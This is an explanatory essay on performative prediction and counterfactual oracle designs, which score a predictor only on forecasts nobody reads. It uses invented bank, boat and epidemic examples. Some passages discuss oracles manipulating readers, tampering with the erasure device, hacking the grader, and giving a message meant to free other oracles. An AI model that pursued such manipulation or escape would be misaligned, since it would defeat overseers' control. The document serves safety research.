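# Predicting as if the prediction had no effect: causal and counterfactual designs

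## How a forecast can change its own outcome, and four things a predictor might aim at

Some forecasts change what they forecast. When a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will fail, some depositors who read it withdraw their money, which makes failure more likely. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual aim as finding models that work well on the data that the models themselves induce. Other proposals aim for predictors (any systems that output a forecast or a probability) that forecast what would happen if nobody reacted to the forecast.

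Take a bank, then. It is imaginary, and its numbers come from no study and have nothing to recommend them beyond easy arithmetic. If nobody publishes a forecast, the bank fails within the year with probability 0.10. If somebody publishes a probability of failure p, and the depositors read it, the bank fails with probability

h(p) = 0.10 + 0.6p.

So a published forecast of 0.50 raises the chance of failure to 0.40. The response function h gives the probability of the event once people have read the forecast p. For simplicity, the example sets h(0) to 0.10, the same probability as when no forecast is published. Real depositors might find a published zero reassuring or suspicious.

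*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a fictitious bank in 1932, the Last National Bank, that was sound until a rumour of insolvency made it insolvent. Merton contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not alter its orbit. He also noted the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true.

*Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) gives evidence on how steep h is for real banks, using newspaper reports of 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. A run raised a bank's annual probability of failure by 38 percentage points, against a base rate of 0.89%. Banks in the weakest tenth failed in 59% of their runs, while the strongest seldom failed. Only 11% of the 53 runs that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion ended in failure. In the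 example, moving p from 0 to 1 adds 60 points, more than even a certain run would add at an average bank, so the imaginary bank is a fragile one.

It is also hard to tell afterwards what effect a public warning had. The Office of Thrift Supervision, in *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008), said the immediate cause of IndyMac's closing was a run that followed the release of a senator's letter doubting the bank's viability. Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion in 11 business days. The Treasury Office of Inspector General, in its *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009), concluded that the run contributed to the timing of the closing, but that the underlying cause was unsound management and the bank was already heading for probable failure. Both agencies agree that the bank was in distress and that depositors ran. They give different weight to how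 the bank would have fared without the letter, which nobody observed.

### Four forecasts for one bank

The *no-influence forecast* is the forecast of what would happen if the forecast itself had no effect. For the bank it is 0.10. The *baseline* is the situation assumed in place of the forecast's real effect, which here is silence. Publishing 0.10 raises the probability of failure to 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.16, so anyone who checks the forecast against what happens after publication will find it too low.

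A published forecast of 0.16 would be too low, because h(0.16) is 0.196. A forecast of 0.196 would also be too low, because h(0.196) is about 0.218. The corrections shrink each time, and the forecasts settle where p = 0.10 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.25. This is the *fixed point*, the forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

Social scientists argued for decades over whether such a forecast exists. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts how Oskar Morgenstern held in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were in general impossible, since a public forecast can negate itself, and how Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, answered him in 1954 with fixed-point theorems. The theorems need h to be continuous. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate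 Performative Predictions*, give a case where it is not: officials order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then leads to few cases, any other forecast leads to many, and no number is right. (Perdomo proves that one can always find accurate predictors efficiently, however forecasts influence outcomes, but his predictors may randomise, and they need only pass a chosen collection of tests to within a small error.)

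There may also be more than one fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives its own bank example, in which a curved response function has fixed points at 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. A newspaper could publish either 0.10 or 0.90 about the same bank and be right.

The third target is whatever forecast earns the best score. Suppose that the forecaster's penalty is the squared error: (1 − p)² if the bank fails, p² if it survives. The expected penalty is

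h(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − h(p))p² = h(p) − 2p·h(p) + p² = 0.10 + 0.40p − 0.20p².

The expected penalty has slope 0.40 − 0.40p, which is positive everywhere below p = 1, so the penalty is smallest at p = 0, where it is 0.10. The bank still fails with probability 0.10 after a published forecast of zero. The forecaster therefore gets a lower expected penalty by announcing that failure is impossible, which it knows is false, than by publishing the fixed point, where the expected penalty is 0.1875. *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper in which Perdomo and colleagues founded the field, calls this third target the *performative optimum*. The fixed point corresponds to the paper's notion of *performative stability*.

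The last target is a forecast under a stated policy. Suppose the government guarantees all deposits, so that nobody has a reason to run, and the bank then fails only because of bad loans, with probability 0.05 whatever forecast is published. The forecast "0.05 if there is a guarantee" stays true after publication. *Bank Runs Deposit Insurance and Liquidity*, the classic model by Diamond and Dybvig, describes how runs can make healthy banks fail and how deposit insurance can prevent runs. The weakness of this target is that somebody has to carry out the policy. "If there is no guarantee" is also a policy, but under it the probability of failure is again h(p), which depends on the published forecast, so the earlier problems return.

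| Target | Forecast | Chance of failure after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-influence forecast | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.138 |
| Fixed point | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Best expected score | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Forecast under a guarantee | 0.05 | 0.05, if the guarantee is in force | 0.0475 |

### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A fuller graph of the bank needs four nodes: loan quality, the forecast, withdrawals and failure. Arrows run from the forecast to withdrawals and from withdrawals to failure. Arrows also run from loan quality to the other three, because the forecaster studies the loans, depositors also learn about them in other ways, and bad loans can make a bank fail without a run. A *structural causal model* adds a rule for each variable that computes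 its value from its direct causes and chance.

*Conditioning* on a forecast of 0.50, written P(failure | forecast = 0.50), means looking only at the banks that received that forecast, which will mostly be banks with bad loans. *Intervening*, written P(failure | do(forecast = 0.50)), means setting the forecast to 0.50 from outside, whatever the loans are like, which cuts the arrow from loans to forecast. The response function uses intervention, so Boeken and colleagues define a forecast F of an outcome Y as correct when F = P(Y | do(F)).

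They also use graphs to determine when a conditional forecast is unaffected by the feedback. The graph alone guarantees a correct conditional forecast exactly when the conditions block every route by which the forecast could bear on the outcome. For example, a forecast of bank failure has to condition on both withdrawals and loan quality. Withdrawals alone are not enough, even if the forecast acts only through them, because heavy withdrawals after a mild forecast are a sign of bad loans, and bad loans cause failure directly. The forecast therefore still matters to the probability of failure at a given level of withdrawals.

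A *counterfactual* is a question about one particular case. For example, if the newspaper published 0.25 and the bank failed, would it also have failed had the newspaper published nothing? Suppose a single random number U, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, determines the outcome in both situations, and the bank fails whenever U is below h(p). The failed bank had U below 0.25, and it would have failed without a forecast only if U was below 0.10, so the probability is 0.10/0.25 = 0.40. If U is instead drawn independently for each situation, the response function is the same, but the probability drops to 0.10. No experiment with published forecasts could distinguish these two models, because nobody sees the same bank both with and without its forecast. Statisticians call the bank's outcomes in the two situations its potential outcomes. The no-influence forecast is made before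 the bank's outcome is known, so it needs only the probability of failure under the intervention.

### Why a proper score stops protecting honesty

A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability, provided that the report does not change the outcome. Squared error qualifies. If the bank fails with a fixed probability q, the expected penalty for reporting p is

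q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the event, but can remove the other term by reporting p = q. Boeken and colleagues trace an explicit statement of the proviso about influence to McCarthy in 1956.

For the bank, h(p) replaces q, so the forecaster can change the uncertainty. If the forecaster lowers the forecast from the fixed point, 0.25, to 0.24, the probability of failure falls to 0.244. The forecast is now off by 0.004, which adds 0.000016 to the expected squared error, but the drop in uncertainty subtracts about 0.003. The score therefore rewards a slightly dishonest forecast. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, also rewards forecasting below the fixed point. Its penalty is unlimited if the forecast is zero and the bank fails, so its best forecast for this bank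 is about 0.047 rather than 0, which is still less than a fifth of the fixed point.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule (one where only the true report is best), some response functions have a single fixed point that is not the best report. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how response functions vary, the best report is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the range. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter experts from manipulation.

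The scores can be partly repaired. For events with two outcomes and bounded influence, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules whose best report is arbitrarily close to a fixed point, though they also show that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Such a rule brings the bank's forecaster to 0.25, but fixed points have problems of their own. In the example with three fixed points, honest forecasts of 0.10 and 0.90 have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so a forecaster scored on accuracy has no reason to prefer the one after which the bank probably survives.

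### Why aim at the no-influence forecast

The score-seeking forecaster looks almost harmless so far, since publishing a forecast of zero keeps depositors calm. But suppose the bank is weaker, and fails with probability 0.30 if no forecast is published and 0.30 + 0.6p if the forecast is p. The expected squared error is then 0.30 − 0.20p², which is smallest at p = 1. The best-scoring forecast is therefore that the bank will certainly fail, and publishing it raises the chance of failure from 0.30 to 0.90. The score doesn't penalize this increase, and it favors the forecast because a bank that almost surely fails is easier to predict.

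Designers want the no-influence target because a predictor whose score depends on outcomes it can move may gain by moving them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argue that most oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions, would have a motive to manipulate their users through their answers. They assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle to cover the hardest case. The weak bank example suggests that the motive requires only a score and a steep enough response function, though great intelligence would make the manipulation much more effective. Oesterheld and colleagues, whose subject is fixed points, say in passing that ideally such systems would "not think about how to influence the world at all".

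A predictor with an incentive to influence outcomes will not necessarily learn to do so, because that depends on how people train it. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* points out that a system trained on historical data gains nothing during training by steering outcomes, because the data are already fixed. This is why designs vary. Armstrong and O'Rourke would score the predictor only in rare random cases in which nobody reads its answer. Other designs change the objective or the training method so that the predictor gets no credit for its forecast's effect.

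We need to check what each design computes for the bank, since a method that ignores influence while learning may still end up at 0.25 rather than 0.10. "The bank without the forecast" may also not be a definite situation, because if the newspaper publishes a forecast every week, a week without one is news too. If a rival paper publishes its own number whenever this one is silent, it is unclear whose influence the design has left out. Even if the design delivers exactly 0.10, the probability of failure rises to 0.16 once depositors read it, and a regulator has to decide what to do with a forecast that was right about a world in which nobody had seen it.

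## Scoring a predictor only when nobody reads the forecast

The *counterfactual oracle*, which Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed in 2017 and revised in 2018, is a predictor that earns a reward only on rare, randomly chosen occasions when nobody sees its answer. It must answer before the random draw, so it does best by giving the answer that would earn the most reward if there were no readers to influence.

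### The reward and the proof

Suppose someone asks the oracle whether the bank will fail within the year. The oracle writes its answer into a sealed store. A random device then triggers the *erasure event*, E, with some small probability ε. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. After the year ends, an automatic judge compares the stored answer with what happened to the bank and scores the oracle, without human involvement. If E does not happen, the oracle gets a score of zero and its operators shut it down. People read the answer only after that, when nothing they do can add to the oracle's reward.

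Write F for the outcome, o for the answer, S(F, o) for the score, and I_E for a number that is 1 when E happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

I_E · S(F, o).

With 𝔼 for an expected value, the expected reward for the answer o is

P(E) · 𝔼(S(F, o) | E, o),

so long as the answer cannot change the chance of erasure. Let S be minus the squared error. Among the erased cases, the squared error is smallest when o equals the mean outcome, 𝔼(F | E, o). That expression still contains o, which is the same loop that led to the fixed point. But an erased answer reaches nobody and so makes no difference to the outcome. This means that

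𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E),

and the loop disappears. The best answer is 𝔼(F | E), the mean outcome when the answer is erased.

For the bank, let F be 1 if it fails and 0 if it survives, and suppose the newspaper prints nothing when E happens. The expected reward is −ε(0.09 + (o − 0.10)²), which is highest at 0.10, the no-influence forecast. For the weaker bank, which fails with probability 0.30 when no forecast is printed, the expected reward is −ε(0.21 + (o − 0.30)²), which is highest at 0.30. By contrast, the best forecast for that bank under an ordinary squared-error score was certain failure. Neither expression contains the response function h. The size of ε doesn't affect which forecast is best, so in theory erasing one forecast in a million would work as well as erasing one in two.

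The proviso about the chance of erasure is needed because the scoring can give the oracle a reason to change that chance. With squared error as the penalty, an erasure lowers the oracle's score by 0.09 on average even if it answers perfectly, while a read answer leaves the score unchanged. An oracle that could tamper with the random device would therefore gain by preventing erasures. If the designers add 1 to the score for an erased answer so that it is never negative, the oracle would gain by causing erasures instead. In ordinary scoring, adding a constant makes no difference.

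### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke illustrated the design with a small simulation in which a neural network with 128 hidden units forecasts the profits of 26 companies. If nobody reads the forecasts, company i earns 26 − i, so the first company earns 25 and the last earns nothing. If the forecasts are public, each company earns 70% of that baseline plus 60% of its forecast, so a high forecast is partly self-fulfilling.

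They reported the results as two error curves. The set-up alone determines the errors a perfect learner ends up with. A network that has learned the baseline profits exactly makes no error on hidden forecasts. When it publishes a forecast of 25 for the first company, that company earns 17.5 + 15 = 32.5. Every company earns 1.3 times its published forecast, so the error is 0.3 times the baseline profit, and the mean squared error over all 26 companies is about 19.1. More training cannot reduce this error, because it comes from the choice of target.

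The fixed-point forecast x solves x = 0.7b + 0.6x, where b is the baseline profit, so it is 1.75 times the baseline. For the first company that is 43.75. If published, the forecast would be exactly right. Its mean squared error would be about 119.5 when measured against what the companies earn when nobody reads a forecast.

The simulation illustrates the design's target, a forecast that is correct if nobody reads it, and how far that forecast can be from the truth once people have read it. It does not test manipulation by a very capable oracle, which was the reason for the design. Profits follow the two formulas exactly, so a forecaster cannot reduce uncertainty, as it might by announcing certain failure to make a bank more predictable. The forecast that scores best after publication is therefore the fixed point. The network also has no way to reach the judge or the random device.

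### The same idea as supervised learning

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the design in familiar machine-learning terms. In *supervised learning*, a system trains on examples labeled with the right answer. Dai's oracle trains only on erased episodes, and its loss, the penalty that training reduces, is a simple distance between its answer and the label. Whoever or whatever produces the label may see the question but not the oracle's answer. Training continues for as long as the oracle is in use, so that it can adjust when the world changes. A random draw picks the training episodes, so "erasure" just means that the current episode has become a training example. The newspaper would hold back a few forecasts at random, wait until the year ended, and train on those.

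Dai pointed out that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already described much the same thing under the name *counterfactual oversight*. The idea is older than the oracle paper, since Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for a project called "Counterfactual Human Oversight". Christiano started from the amount of human effort that supervision takes. His *Human in counterfactual loop* considers an autonomous system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery, and makes far more decisions than a person could review. Before each decision, the system flips a biased coin that comes up heads, say, 0.001% of the time. On heads, a human looks at the case and gives feedback, possibly long after the decision. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts the feedback the human would give on heads and acts on that prediction.

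This has the same form as 𝔼(F | E), where F is the human's judgment and E is the coin landing heads. It also widens the range of questions, because a program can check whether a bank failed but a human has to judge whether a trade was ethically acceptable. The human must make that judgment without having seen the system's prediction. Christiano claimed that with a strong predictor, any failure would come either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake that a real human overseer would also have made.

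His *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why the draw should come after the learner has answered. If any case may become a training case and the learner cannot predict which, then training cases do not noticeably differ from the rest, so a learner that behaves well on training cases must also behave well on the others. He thought this precaution excessive for most uses at the time, and said he'd be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator for it. He was interested in it because an almost perfectly robust version exists and adds fairly little overhead.

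Christiano also asked whether the oracle needed a reward at all. Armstrong (2019) answered in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it does not. He proposed a predictor that forecasts the next observation from a sequence of past observations and its own past predictions. A special message e appears in the sequence whenever an erasure has happened. The designers take the predictor's best forecast of the next observation on the assumption that e comes next, whether or not it does. If no information leaks, the next observation given e has the same probability whatever the prediction was, which is the same independence condition as in the original proof.

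Armstrong also suggested using this version to measure how manipulative a prediction might be, by taking the gap between the forecast that assumes e and the forecast that does not. For the bank, the two forecasts would be 0.10 and 0.25, a gap of 0.15. If there are several fixed points, the gap depends on which one the predictor finds. Getting the forecast that does not assume e also requires running the self-confirming predictor that the design was meant to replace, though nobody has to publish its output.

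In the sequence version, the data include examples of what follows e only because real erasures sometimes occur. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI", suggests asking such a system for the probability of an event on the assumption that its output is immediately deleted, even if nobody ever deletes it. The paper also warns that if the assumed scenario contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. Occasional real erasures would supply the missing cases.

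Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that anyone who has read the answer knows that the premise "I never learn this answer" is false, so the answer describes the wrong world. Erasures do not answer this objection, which is about how useful the forecast is. Whether the oracle can learn to give the forecast is a separate question that depends on four practical conditions.

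### What the proof takes for granted

This design requires a grader that the predictor cannot corrupt. Alex Turner, commenting under Dai's post, objected that a physical machine computes the loss and is not causally independent of the oracle's output. He argued that making the grader very hard to hack would run into the same trouble as trying to keep a dangerous system in a box, because the system would still be looking for ways around the precautions. Dai replied that storing the answer in a memory buffer and comparing it with a separately produced label seemed much less risky than letting people act on the answer first. Christiano thought the worry did not apply here, since gradient descent, the usual training method, would not push a system towards hacking the grader.

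Dai then pointed out that training on episodes without hacking cannot separate a system that minimizes the true distance between its answer and the label from one that minimizes the number the grader reports, because the two behave identically in those episodes. Even the first kind of system could reduce the true distance by changing the label. The designers want a system that minimizes the true distance while reasoning as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does have some. Dai called that a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce. So the erasure rule removes the reward for influencing readers, but it does nothing about a system that has learned some other goal. The danger is remote for a forecaster that outputs only a number between 0 and 1, but less so for an oracle that writes long texts and has some model of the computer it runs on.

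The oracle must also care about only one episode. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, the post where Armstrong presented the design, a reader imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same manipulative message. Even with frequent erasures, someone eventually reads the message, and the oracle then collects the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic, and that if a human is going to read the answer, the episode ends first. The reader asked why anyone should assume that the oracle would care about only one episode. Armstrong answered that the designers choose its reward, and can both define it over a single episode and train the oracle that way.

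Whether training produces a system with such a short horizon depends on the algorithm. Ofer, a commenter on Dai's post, described an algorithm that randomizes all of a model's parameters whenever it fails an episode and leaves them unchanged when it succeeds. After a long run, the surviving model will be one that helps itself succeed in future episodes, even though each update depends on only one episode. Ofer later agreed that the argument does not apply to gradient descent, and Christiano said that most algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, to optimizing reward within the episode. Evan Hubinger was less reassured because he thought training might more easily find systems that optimize for later episodes, even if nothing in the training rewards them for it.

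Human habits can spoil the single episode as well. Suppose that after an erasure the newspaper asks again at once, and keeps asking until it gets a number it may print. An erased answer then leads to a published forecast instead of silence, so the chance of failure after an erasure is h of that later forecast. If the oracle gives the same answer each time, the only consistent answer solves o = 0.10 + 0.6o, which gives 0.25. Re-asking therefore turns the counterfactual oracle back into a fixed-point forecaster, even though the judge and the random device work perfectly.

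One reader of *Oracle paper* proposed letting people ask again and having the oracle assume that all its later answers will also go unread. Armstrong objected that the oracle would then describe a world in which n erasures happened in a row, which has probability εⁿ. If ε is one in a hundred, the chance of three in a row is one in a million, and he expected the person asking to behave oddly by then. He preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid asking again.

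Shutting the oracle down does not remove every link between episodes. Another reader pointed out that an oracle might treat its own answer as evidence about other oracles. If it gives a message that would free all oracles, similar oracles in similar positions probably gave that message earlier, and one of them may already have escaped and be about to free this one. The answer does not affect the past, but it changes the oracle's estimate of what happened. An oracle that reasons only about the causal effects of its answer would ignore this. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls oracles that consider such links "acausal", and concludes that an oracle that ignored both these links and the causal effects of its answer would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default.

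The draw has to be unforeseeable, though the reason is not quite the obvious one. Suppose the oracle has a clue that makes erasure more or less likely. Its best answer is still the mean outcome in erased cases with that clue, so partial foresight does not give it a motive to manipulate anybody. But if the clue rules out erasure, then every answer earns zero, and the reward no longer favors any answer over another. Those are also the cases in which people read what it says. Christiano's ordering, with the draw after the answer, prevents this unless the oracle can predict the device itself. (Silence that follows from a newspaper's editorial judgment rather than from a random device raises a different problem, because the erased cases may then be unusual ones.)

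Randomly erasing forecasts during live use also distinguishes two predictors that historical data cannot. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes how supervised training on historical data leaves open whether a system has learned to predict the real world, including the effect of its own predictions, or a world without that effect. If forecasts are erased with probability 0.001, a predictor of the first kind that cannot foresee the draw would answer about 0.2496 for the bank, since a reader almost always sees its forecast. In each erased episode, its expected squared error is about 0.022 higher than that of a predictor answering 0.10. Training on erased episodes therefore moves the system away from the first kind of prediction, but slowly if erasures are rare.

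### The cost of rare erasures

The proof holds for any positive ε, but a small ε can make learning very slow. A newspaper that makes one forecast a year for each of 5,000 banks, all like the one in the example, would get about five erasures a year with ε at one in a thousand. It would need 16 erasures, or a little over three years, to separate a failure rate of 0.10 from 0.25 by two standard errors. Estimating a rate of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.01 would take 900 erasures, or 180 years. If the newspaper erased one forecast in ten, it would reach 900 in under two years, but it would publish no forecast for about 500 banks each year. Real banks differ and their failure rates change over time, so a real newspaper would need more erasures.

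These figures assume that the oracle learns from outcomes, as in Dai's version. An oracle that learns only from its own rewards is much slower. It would have to try each answer in about 630 erased episodes before the average scores showed, by the same two standard errors, that 0.10 beats 0.25. In the original design, the oracle also gets a zero for every answer that people read, and a learner that cannot distinguish those zeros from real scores needs about 800 erased episodes for each answer. The zeros slow learning but don't change which answer scores best. The simplest remedy is to skip the training update for episodes in which people read the answer.

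An untrained oracle that writes text and explores at random might produce something harmful by accident, and people read its answers with probability 1 − ε from the first day. Nothing in the reward favors harmful text, so the chance for any one answer should be tiny. But if ε is also tiny, people will read many answers before the first training update. It seems sensible to train the oracle in isolation first and use erasures later to adjust it.

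How often, then, should a designer erase? Suppose each silence costs the public one unit, and each published forecast costs v units per unit of squared error in the estimate of the no-influence probability. After n erasures that squared error averages 0.09/n. Over N forecasts the total cost is about

n + 0.09vN/n,

which is smallest when n = 0.3√(vN). With v = 100 and 5,000 forecasts, the best number of erasures is about 212, or 4% of the forecasts. With 500,000 forecasts it is about 2,120, or 0.4%. The right ε therefore shrinks as the oracle answers more questions of the same kind, while the number of erasures still has to grow.

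Christiano reached a similar conclusion about the consultation rate without the algebra. A sophisticated system could learn a human's views from very few consultations by drawing on everything else it knows about people, and many similar systems could share their data. But a weak system may need to consult the human regularly, and the human needs some practice to stay competent. He thought one person might look after a warehouse of thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day.

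### Holdout groups in medicine and public policy

No test of the oracle itself seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest developed work is on medical risk scores, where the predictor is an ordinary statistical model and nobody fears that it will manipulate whoever scores it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) addresses a problem hospitals already have. A high score prompts a doctor to treat, treatment lowers the patient's risk, and a model refitted to the resulting data then underestimates how dangerous the patient's condition was. The paper proposes withholding scores from a random set of patients and fitting the next model to them.

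Their main example is ASPRE, a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Women in the holdout set would get no ASPRE score at their first scan, and their doctors would treat them according to best practice without it. As with the oracle, the design withholds the forecast and changes nothing else. The researchers note that fitting the model to patients who received a score and then went untreated would not be enough.

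They also explain why they do not want a fixed point. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk untreated and a 10% risk treated, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. The fixed point might be a score of 30%, which is correct given the mild treatment it prompts, but the doctor cannot tell from it that the untreated risk is 50%.

Holdout patients lose the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that going without a holdout may be even less ethical, because every alternative they consider exposes the whole population to inaccurate scores. They assume, among other things, that true risk drifts over time, so new holdouts are needed. Under their assumptions, the total cost for a population of N grows no faster than N to the power 2/3. At that rate, a population a thousand times larger would have about a hundred times the total cost, or a tenth as much per person.

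*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a field trial that used the same kind of random split. A mental health centre used a model to decide whom to contact, and the researchers randomly assigned people either to be eligible for extra outreach or to get only the existing services. They did this partly to find out who benefits from outreach and partly to check the accuracy of the model's predictions, which the extra outreach would otherwise have obscured.

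*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) addresses the data wasted by such designs. Evaluating a model only on a randomized trial's untreated control group gives an unbiased estimate but discards the data from treated patients. The paper's method, NPW, uses both groups. In the paper's experiments, it picked the better model more reliably than evaluation on the control group alone, across a range of sample sizes and treatment effects. A counterfactual oracle discards even more data, since it learns nothing from any forecast that somebody read. With an erasure probability ε of one in a thousand, it discards 99.9% of its experience. Using some of that data would require modelling how readers respond, which the erasures were supposed to make unnecessary.

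## Whether the world without the forecast is well defined

The counterfactual oracle's answer for the bank was 0.10 only because the example assumed that depositors don't react when the newspaper prints no forecast. But suppose the newspaper prints a forecast for this bank every year, and one year it leaves the space blank. Depositors may suspect that the editor is withholding bad news. If they react as they would to a forecast of 0.30, the bank fails with probability 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.28. The self-fulfilling forecast, at the fixed point, is only 0.25, so the forecast meant to exclude its own influence would be the higher of the two.

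### Five ways to take a forecast away

At least five situations could count as the world in which the forecast had no effect:

- the predictor makes a forecast and nobody reads it;
- nobody makes a forecast;
- this predictor doesn't exist;
- no predictor of its kind exists;
- people read the forecast and don't react.

Armstrong and O'Rourke chose the unread forecast. Two invented cases show how much the choice can matter.

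Every evening, a coastal weather service publishes the number of boats it expects to need rescue the next day, out of a local fleet of 100. In tomorrow's rough weather, one in every hundred boats that sail will need rescue. If the bulletin fails to appear, skippers fear that the service is holding back news of a storm, and only 20 boats sail. If the service announced a week ago that it would make no forecast this evening, skippers go by yesterday's bulletin and 60 sail. If the service had never existed, they would use a neighbouring country's forecast, and 50 would sail. In a world without weather forecasting, they would look at the sky, and 90 would sail. If they read the bulletin and ignored it, 80 would sail, as they had planned this afternoon.

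In the other case, an epidemic has 1,000 new cases this week, and a health agency forecasts the number of weekly cases four weeks from now. If nobody reads the forecast, people still follow the news and take some care, and cases grow by 10% a week. If the agency makes no forecast, an emergency plan closes the schools as a precaution, and cases fall by 10% a week. If the agency doesn't exist, the government relies on a university's model and keeps cases level. If there are no epidemic models, people react only to the illness they see around them, and cases grow by 30% a week. If people read the warnings and change nothing, cases grow by 50% a week.

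| Baseline | Boats that sail | Expected rescues | Cases after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the forecast | 20 | 0.2 | 1,460 |
| Nobody makes a forecast | 60 | 0.6 | 660 |
| This predictor doesn't exist | 50 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| No predictor of its kind exists | 90 | 0.9 | 2,860 |
| People read it and don't react | 80 | 0.8 | 5,060 |

The order of the baselines differs between the two cases. The last row also depends on what people do when they don't react to the forecast. The figure of 5,060 assumes that they ignore both the forecast and the sick people around them. If they ignored only the forecast, they would presumably behave as they do when it goes unread, and there would be 1,460 cases.

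### The argument that nothing selects a baseline

These cases support a general argument against the idea that a no-influence forecast has a definite target:

1. A no-influence forecast is a forecast of the outcome in a situation where the forecast has no effect.
2. Several modest changes to the actual situation would each remove the effect.
3. The outcome differs from one change to another.
4. Nothing in the question "what would happen if the forecast had no effect?" picks out one of the changes.
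5. Therefore the question has no single right answer until somebody adds something to it.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim and is often false. For example, all five baselines give the same date for the return of Halley's comet. A forecaster can test the premise in a given case by estimating the outcome under each baseline and comparing the results. If the bank's numbers ranged from 0.10 to 0.11, a regulator could ignore the argument. Premises 2 and 4 are more contentious, because people routinely answer what-if questions without listing every way the "if" might have come about.

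### Nearest worlds

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis separately developed the standard philosophical account of when counterfactuals are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), their versions share the idea that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and the closest ones differ least from the actual world. If one of the five baselines is closer to the actual world than the others, premise 4 fails.

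Closeness between worlds needs a measure. Lewis at first relied on an intuitive sense of overall similarity. Kit Fine objected that a world where Nixon presses the button to launch nuclear missiles and a short circuit stops them is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. Lewis's first proposal therefore implied, wrongly, that pressing the button would not have led to war. In 1979 Lewis replaced it with a ranked list of criteria. The most important is avoiding large, widespread breaches of natural law, the second is matching actual history exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is avoiding small local breaches. Approximate similarity of particular facts counts for little or nothing.

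This ranking does distinguish between the baselines. A world without weather forecasting is far away because it departs from our history generations ago. A world where skippers read the bulletin and all ignore it seems to need a small miracle in each skipper's head, and a hundred of those begin to look like a widespread breach. The closest world matches ours until this evening, when a single fault keeps the bulletin off the air. But in that world skippers expect a hidden storm and stay in port, so it gives the wrong answer to someone who wants to know how the fleet behaves when it isn't thinking about forecasts. They also couldn't prefer a world where the bulletin is off the air and the fleet still behaves much as it really did, because that brings back the kind of similarity that led to the mistake about Nixon.

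Even a good measure of closeness can leave two worlds tied. In an election with two similar candidates, their supporters might all be willing to vote for whichever has the better chance, and use a published forecast to decide which that is. Without a forecast, they might settle on either. For Lewis, if the two worlds are equally close, it is false that the first candidate would have won and also false that she would not have. Stalnaker held that there is always a single closest world, though it may be indeterminate which world that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* explains that he treated such cases as a kind of vagueness, in which the claim is true on one way of settling which world is closest and false on another.

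For a forecaster the two views are much the same, since neither gives a number. A forecaster could give a probability if the tied worlds had weights. A fair coin that nobody flipped would have landed heads with probability one half, because the coin's fairness determines the weights, but the voters in this election provide no such weights.

(There may not be a closest world at all. The fault could strike a minute before the first skipper looks at the bulletin, or a second, or a tenth of a second, and each later fault preserves more of actual history. Lewis made the same point about a line one inch long: however slightly longer one imagines it, a smaller increase is possible. Stalnaker answered that tiny differences usually don't count, and a tenth of a second surely doesn't matter to a skipper.)

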